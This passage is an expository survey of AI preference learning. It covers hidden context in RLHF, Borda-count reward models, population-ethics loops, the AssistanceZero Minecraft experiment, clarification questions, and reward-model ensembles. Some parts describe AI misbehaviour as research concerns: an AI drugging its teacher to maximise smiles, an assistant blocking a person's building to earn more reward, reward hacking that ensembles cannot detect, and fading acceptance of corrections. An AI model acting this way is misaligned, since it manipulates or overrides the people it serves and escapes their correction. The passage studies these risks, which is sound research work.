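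How the robot recognises objects also matters. A purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces, is midway between red and blue in colour. A robot that looks next at the sharpness of its edges will treat it as closer to a rube, while one that looks at its overall roundness might treat it as closer to a blegg.

Finally, Armstrong imagines a stream of objects that resemble neither rubes nor bleggs, some alive and some glowing, and a button that stops them from arriving. If the utility function covers only the bins, the robot can ignore the objects and gains nothing by pressing the button. With the original belt scores, it loses 4.44 points when a rube leaves the room and 2 when a blegg does. A cautious robot that considers an object half rube and half blegg might give up as much as 3.2 points to keep it out. The meta-preference that removed the odd belt scores would also remove the robot's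 reason to avoid this unfamiliar situation.

### When the circumstances are hidden

Some apparent contradictions disappear once the AI knows the circumstances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire, build a shelter or create a sculpture. If the AI knows her purpose, it can learn a separate utility function for each one. Otherwise, it will see her reverse her preference for no apparent reason.

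*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It studies hidden context in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to score highly on that model. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a talk on the work, gives the example of people rating summaries. Their ratings may depend partly on facts about the raters that the reward model never receives, though developers assume that the ratings depend only on the quality of the summary.

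The reward model usually assumes Boltzmann-rational choices from a single utility function. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted function ranks options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that they define as

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The sum runs over all n options, and an option beats itself with probability 0.5. The Borda count depends on how often an option wins, but not on how much better it is when it does.

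Suppose Ana has the mountain lover's scores when she travels alone, which is 55% of the time, and the sea lover's scores when she travels with her sister. She always chooses correctly for the trip, but the assistant cannot tell whether her sister is going.

| Booking | Average utility | Borda count | Borda count with a worse ticket added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain trip | 5.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Sea trip | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
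| Flexible ticket | 6 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The ticket has the highest average utility, but an assistant that follows the fitted function books the mountains. With only these three options, the ticket can never have the highest Borda count outright. It always beats one trip and loses to the other, so its count stays at 0.50, while the more popular trip has at least that much. The last column adds a second flexible ticket worth 5 on every occasion. Ana would never choose it, but the first ticket beats it every time and now has the highest count.

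### A large loss that disappears

The main example in the paper is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college in the United States. One possible answer describes the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and prefer other content, so training on their feedback leads it to mention the grant less often. This change helps most users slightly but deprives low-income students of information they need.

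Let 80% of the users have high incomes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest, and add some invented scores:

| Answer | Worth to a high-income student | Worth to a low-income student | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Leaves the grant out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The answer that includes the grant scores 3.2 points higher on average. The fitted reward model gives the other answer a higher score because that answer wins 80% of the comparisons. If the grant were worth 2,000 to a low-income student, neither the comparisons nor the fitted model would change.

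The two methods agree when hidden context affects all options alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking then matches the ranking by average utility, provided the variation is independent between options and not too unusual in shape. Without such a condition, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Fitting people's numerical scores by least squares would recover it if the scores were accurate.

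Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging also has a risk, because a small group with extreme preferences can determine the result. The Borda count limits that group's influence, but it can reward dishonesty. Someone who expects a close contest may help her favourite by claiming to dislike its main rival.

### Learning a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible utilities for each option instead of one score. In one version, option a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and the probability that people prefer a to b is

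Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values. In either case, the spread describes disagreement between contexts, so it can remain however much data the model receives.

They tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. People had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the researchers hid which standard applied. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They also measured how often it scored the more helpful answer higher on ordinary prompts.

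| Reward model trained on both halves | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, judged cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions judge each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. They made fewer harmful choices because they were cautious about answers on which the two standards disagreed. Learning a distribution did not reduce harmful choices by itself, and the models did slightly worse than the ordinary model when they judged answers by the mean.

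The mean-and-spread models also showed signs of the hidden context. The answers themselves explained at least 77% of the variation in utility when a model was trained on a single standard, but only 53% when the training data mixed the two. Such a drop could alert a developer to missing context.

This helps less in the Pell Grant case. If the only evidence is that 80% of users prefer one answer to the other, many combinations of means and spreads fit it, so it doesn't show how much the other 20% lose. To find out, the developer would have to record users' income or ask them how much the information matters.

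### Principles that form a loop

Knowing all the circumstances might still not produce a consistent ranking. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers in this field have found sets of attractive principles that no ranking can satisfy together. The simplest case Eckersley describes comes from Gustaf Arrhenius, and we can illustrate it with four populations:

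- A has a million people, each with a welfare of 100.
- B has the same people at 101, plus a much larger crowd at 1.
- C has as many people as B, all at 2.
- D has as many people as C, all at 3.

B is at least as good as A if adding lives worth living and improving everyone else's life cannot make things worse. C is at least as good as B if a large enough gain for the larger group, together with equality, makes up for the smaller group's loss. D is better than C because everyone is better off. But A is at least as good as D if some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. Together, these claims imply that D is better than itself.

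Eckersley argues that learning values from people does not avoid the problem. If supervisors hold all four principles, their pairwise choices will contain the loop, and a system that must output one complete ranking will violate at least one principle. Some philosophers drop one of the principles, but he doesn't think developers should do the same, because there is too little agreement about which one to drop.

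He proposes building the uncertainty into the objective. One way is to let the system treat some pairs as incomparable. At least two comparisons in the loop must then stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. The other way is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link in a loop of n principles, so the probabilities of breaking each link must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With four principles, the system must accept at least a 25% chance of violating some particular principle.

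These bounds show how much uncertainty the principles require, but not how to act on it. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, and finds none ideal. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of objectives.

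The argument matters most for systems that affect who lives and how well. Ana's assistant will never compare populations, but Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and fairness, and thinks they already arise in software that helps allocate medical care.

### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as basic. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If the assistant knows only that Ana prefers the mountains, it has a poor guide to whether she would like a lake. If it also knew she chose the mountains because they are quiet, it could check whether the lake is quiet.

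They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as quiet, adventure and time with her sister. She then weighs these standards against one another as far as she can, and finally decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. The usual reward function is even more limited because it scores one state and action at a time. It cannot easily represent the value of keeping a promise unless the designer includes the promise in the description of the state.

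They would instead align a system with a standard suited to its role. A general assistant should do what a good assistant would do, by norms that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. This changes who decides, but someone still has to decide how a good assistant would weigh Ana's quiet against her sister's company when Ana herself has no settled view. Hughes and Nguyen propose that a system facing such a conflict apply an explicit policy and disclose the rule it used to make the trade-off. Ana could then object to the rule, which she cannot do if it is hidden in a fitted utility function.

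An approximate utility function may still be good enough in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another. They also concede that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of Ana's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about a new choice. A rough table of scores may serve her well when she is choosing a single holiday within a fixed budget.

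Developers often take a similar view. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book, notes that in practice developers aim to maximise performance on specific skills and do not measure how well a model matches specific values. That is reasonable if the performance test would reveal the harm that matters. In the college example it would not, because a test based on the same users' comparisons would count leaving out the Pell Grant as an improvement.

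## How are these models assessed?

Unlike a chatbot, a toy model has no users to test it, so researchers assess it in other ways, each of which supports a different kind of claim.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the assumptions | The argument contains no mistake | Whether the assumptions hold anywhere |
| Regret is low by a true utility function that the modeller has chosen | The decision rule serves a person with those preferences | Whether it serves anyone else |
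| The method recovers preferences that researchers gave to simulated people | The inference works when people behave as simulated | Whether real people behave that way |
| The decision stays the same when the prior, the human model and the scale change | The decision does not depend on one arbitrary number | Whether the changes covered enough ground |
| The method agrees with human judges | It interprets behaviour roughly as people do | Whether people are right |
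| The effect also appears in a larger system | It does not depend on the model being small | Whether it has the same cause there |

Passing one test is only weak evidence that a model would pass the others. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems do not depend on data about people. The counterfactual agent in the gridworld did well partly because the researchers had stipulated that the mother's answer was correct.

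### Varying two priors at once

A sensitivity analysis needs only the model itself. Suppose the assistant again learns that Ana chose a weekend in the mountains over one by the sea, and that the flexible ticket is worth 6. Let p be its prior that she is a mountain lover, and let q be the probability that she chose Boltzmann-rationally with β = 0.1 instead of by habit. The weekend multiplies the odds that she is a mountain lover by

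(0.5 + 0.231q) / (0.5 − 0.231q)

This factor rises from 1 when q is 0 to 2.7 when q is 1. The table shows which values of p lead to each booking. The headings give the regret if Ana is in fact a sea lover.

| q | Sea trip (regret 0) | Flexible ticket (regret 4) | Mountain trip (regret 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| 0.25 | below 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.54 | above 0.54 |
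| 0.5 | below 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.48 | above 0.48 |
| 0.75 | below 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.42 | above 0.42 |
| 1 | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.36 | above 0.36 |

At p = 0.38, the assistant books the sea if q is below 0.09, the mountains if q is above 0.91, and the flexible ticket in between. A designer who was sure of this prior but had no view on how Ana chooses could defend any of the three bookings.

The assistant books the sea at every value of q if p is below 0.20, and the mountains at every value of q if p is above 0.60. No prior makes it buy the ticket at every value of q. It books the mountains for about half of the combinations of p and q, but that is not a reason to book them, because counting combinations treats them as equally probable.

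Measuring regret only for a sea lover favours an assistant that started out biased towards the sea. For a mountain lover, the regrets of the two trips swap, and the ticket's regret is still 4.

The table also covers only the case in which Ana went to the mountains, which a Boltzmann-rational sea lover does 27% of the time. An assistant that starts at even odds and treats the Boltzmann model as certain books whichever trip she took. Its average regret is 2.7 for such a sea lover and 5 for one who goes by habit. Ignoring the weekend and buying the ticket gives a regret of 4 in both cases, so trusting the Boltzmann model lowers average regret by 1.3 if the model is right and raises it by 1 if it is wrong.

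A conclusion is robust if it holds for every setting that the designer cannot rule out. Suppose the ticket is worth 8 to either kind of Ana, and p is 0.5. The assistant buys the ticket at every q, even if Ana may also have chosen against her taste, and however the designer divides the probability among the three human models. At even odds, the same conclusion holds for any ticket worth more than about 7.3. With the ticket at 8, the assistant's regret is 2 whichever candidate is right. The conclusion also still holds if one candidate's scores are multiplied by up to 1.47, but not if they are tripled.

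### What reviewers objected to

Two of the papers discussed earlier appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that published their reviews. In 2018, three reviewers assessed Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity cannot identify preferences, and in 2020, four reviewers assessed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes. They complained mainly of unrealistic assumptions, missing experiments, and results that the definitions already implied.

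The 2020 model assumes that more of any attribute always makes the person better off. One reviewer found this assumption unjustified, and another warned that a quick reader could miss how much the results depend on it. The second reviewer also objected to additive separability, which makes utility a sum with one term for each attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replied that only one of their propositions needs separability, and that economists routinely assume continuous utility functions that rise with every good.

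Another reviewer criticized the proposed remedies, arguing that a robot required to keep every omitted attribute unchanged would have to keep cutting a growing tree back to its original height. The person would also need to know her true utility function to choose which attributes to give the robot, an objection Neth later raised too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replied that they had not meant to suggest the remedies were easy to implement. The reviewer kept the same assessment because the tree example shows that keeping attributes unchanged could be a bad idea even if it were easy.

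A fourth reviewer rejected the premise of an AI that can perform arbitrary tasks, arguing that engineers design AI systems for specific ones. General-purpose assistants have since weakened this objection. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed function that outputs a single number could capture human preferences, and this remains a serious concern.

The main dispute about the 2018 paper was over how complex human biases are. The paper's proof assumes that adding a map of a person's biases to a program for her policy takes more than 5C extra bits, where C is a constant large enough to satisfy several inequalities in the proof. A reviewer considered this a strong and unjustified assumption, and asked for an upper limit on C.

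A large C also weakens the theorem, because each 10 bits added to C multiplies the paper's bound on how many pairs count as "among the simplest" by about a trillion. The reviewer found the authors' explanation of why the map is complex convincing and raised the score. Critics reopened the question in the 2019 discussion, and it is still unsettled.

Several reviewers thought the results were close to truisms. One restated the 2020 theorems in ordinary language, summarizing the theorem about unlimited damage as the claim that moving arbitrarily far is safe only if one can do so without an arbitrarily large loss. The reviewer could not decide whether this simplicity was a strength, and recommended using linear utility functions and pictures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to present a simpler model with content recommendation as the example, and two reviewers raised their scores.

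A reviewer made a similar complaint about the 2018 paper's half-regret bound, pointing out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. The reviewer advised putting more weight on the results about simplicity, which were new.

In a comment on *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a reader made almost the opposite criticism, that the paper's central definition implies too little. Suppose an AI is certain, whatever happens, that it should maximise how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does can change this reward function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, yet the AI has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The reader also warned that an AI whose prior rules out influence may hold strange beliefs about an environment where influence is plainly possible.

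The reader concluded that the paper's mathematical approach was probably a dead end unless someone added constraints, perhaps by separating the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. The smile example is correct, but the problem is in the reward function rather than in how the AI learns it. The definition prevents an AI from gaining by changing which reward function it learns, but not from every other kind of manipulation.

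The simplest complaint was that experiments were missing. One reviewer of the 2018 paper wanted evidence from people performing tasks, and added that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. A reviewer of the 2020 paper also noted its lack of empirical results.

Theorists can reply that a single counterexample refutes a general claim, even if the example is unrealistic. A model of one agent choosing between cake and death is enough to disprove the claim that a learning rule never gives an AI a reason to avoid a question, and an experiment with people would add nothing to the disproof.

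This defence works only if the case meets the conditions of the claim. For example, the degenerate pairs refute the use of simplicity only if the reasonable pair is longer. The defence also does not cover claims about how often a failure happens, or about remedies, since a remedy that succeeds on one small grid may fail on the next.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Most experiments with assistance games used small grids and about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a person and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players earn 1 point for each correct change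 to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the rewards its actions bring. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. It did not know the plan, so most of its early blocks were wrong, and the reward it shared with the person also depended on what the person did.

The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the probable block at each position and the person's next move. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The table shows results from tests with a simulated person, using plans the assistants had not seen in training.

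| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made PPO slightly more active. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

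The project also tested eight models of human behavior against the recorded moves of five people in 18 building sessions. The researchers scored each model by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model predicts the moves better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser that plans ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
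| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The first model approximates Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption in toy models, and it was the worst at predicting people's behavior. Pure imitation predicted individual moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The researchers chose the combined model to train their final assistant. This supports the earlier warning that the choice of human model matters, although the comparison covers one task and very few players.

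People built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When AssistanceZero had placed several wrong blocks and a player removed one or two, it often removed the rest.

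The theory predicts this last behaviour for an assistant that treats a correction as evidence about the goal. But the study did not test the harder parts of the theory. Every player had a definite plan, and the training and test plans came from the same collection of houses, so the assistant's prior suited the task. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because they found the latter hard to apply to this game. They outline how developers could train language models through assistance games, but leave the training itself to future work.

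### Asking only when the answer matters

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation about whether to ask Ana a question to language models. Its system, REVOIR, generates several weighted guesses about what a user wants. It simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much the answer would improve its response, and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. It asks only if asking is still better than acting immediately.

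One benchmark simulates a household in which an assistant has to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users, it satisfied 59% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56% for new users. A model the benchmark's creators trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. Even without examples, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

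A second experiment, on ambiguous factual questions, compared REVOIR with two other versions. One chose questions to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible, whether or not the answer would improve its response, and the other asked questions until it was confident. With GPT-5.4-mini, one of the language models tested, both needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar accuracy. This agrees with the holiday example, in which a question was worthless if Ana's answer could not change the booking.

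The experiment also tested what happens when users can correct a wrong answer. Suppose Ana is equally likely to prefer either trip, a question bothers her by 1, and correcting a wrong booking bothers her by 1.5. Asking is worth 9, while booking a trip and letting her correct it is worth 9.25 on average. REVOIR responded to this trade-off by asking fewer questions when corrections were available, and its combined number of questions and corrections also fell. With the smaller model used for this comparison, every other method needed more questions and corrections in total than REVOIR.

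All the users in these tests were language models. Human annotators agreed with them about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which suggests that the simulated users are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for people. REVOIR also plans only one question ahead, so it may miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

Language models do not reliably make this calculation unaided. In the factual task, ordinary reasoning models asked for little clarification, and generally asked for less when set to reason more. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models that were told to ask for clarification when they were unsure which object a speaker meant. The models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable request. *Referential Uncertainty in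 Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models asked more often when their beliefs were more spread out, but that this spread was too weak a signal to predict reliably when they should ask.

### Uncertain reward models

Developers who train language models on human feedback can represent uncertainty by using several reward models, called an ensemble, instead of the usual one. When they combine the models' scores, they face a practical version of the choice between averaging the candidates and preparing for the worst.

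Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ways of combining the scores come from one formula. If r is the uncertain reward, the formula replaces it with

−c · log E[exp(−r/c)]

where c is a positive constant. When c is very large, the result is the average score, and when c is close to zero, it is the worst score. A popular shortcut subtracts a penalty for disagreement, equal to the variance divided by 2c. It is exact if the scores follow a bell curve.

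We can apply both versions to a trip that Ana is equally likely to value at 10 or 0. The average value is 5 and the variance is 25.

| c | Trip's value by the full formula | Trip's value by the shortcut | Booking if the ticket is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.88 | 4.88 | Either trip |
| 10 | 3.80 | 3.75 | Flexible ticket |
| 1 | 0.69 | −7.50 | Flexible ticket |

At c = 1, the shortcut gives the trip a value below its worst possible score, which no beliefs about these two candidates could justify. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, but they give a similar example with ten reward models. They suggest setting c equal to the constant that already keeps a language model close to its starting point during training. This leaves one less constant to choose, but it ties together two kinds of caution that they acknowledge designers may want to separate.

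An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging helps. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, four models reduce the variance to 63% of σ² and eight reduce it to 56%, but no number of models reduces it below 50%. The shared part also makes the models agree, so their scores look trustworthy. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect this part from the scores alone. Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

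One experiment compared six ways of combining five reward models on school-level maths problems. A small language model produced 32 answers to each problem, and each method picked one. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, while a perfect selector would have done so for about 37%. Taking the lowest of the five scores, which is the practical version of the worst-case rule, picked a correct answer for 11%. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Using all five models instead of one raised the rate by about 3 percentage points on average and reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answer.

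This resembles the toy result that averaging cannot restore an attribute missing from every candidate. The experiment supports only the general pattern, because it covers one task and the small language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt. Afrin and Shihab also put the reward models on a common scale before combining them, but their comparison of the six methods does not show how much the choice of scale mattered.

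Another approach learns a distribution of rewards for each answer. The first version by Siththaranjan and colleagues used a bell curve, which has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its model starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into possible rewards, and repeating the process produces a distribution that can have any shape. If half of Ana's friends loved an answer and half hated it, the distribution could have two peaks instead of one broad peak in the middle.

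Wang and colleagues compared the results with repeated human ratings and found that the distributions had more peaks when people disagreed more. Across five benchmarks, the model matched or beat alternatives that used the same training data and underlying language model. Choosing answers by a cautious estimate improved its decisions, and language models trained with its rewards performed better. These results support the prediction that a single score hides disagreement, but they don't show whose preference should prevail.

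All of these methods need uncertainty estimates that match the actual rate of error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of producing these estimates and found that the size of the reward model and the model it was trained from mattered most. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among the models in an ensemble was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. Using that disagreement to choose which comparisons to ask people about worked no better than choosing at random. An assistant that relied on such estimates could ask the wrong questions even if it calculated the value of information correctly.

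None of these studies tests the predictions about fading deference or riggable learning. The Minecraft assistant could learn from corrections, but it could not gain by changing the player's plan or by avoiding instructions. To test the predictions directly, researchers would need an AI that can influence what people tell it about their goals, and they would need to know what those people would have said otherwise. They would also have to vary the AI's confidence to see whether it accepts fewer corrections as it becomes more confident, including when it is confident of the wrong goal.
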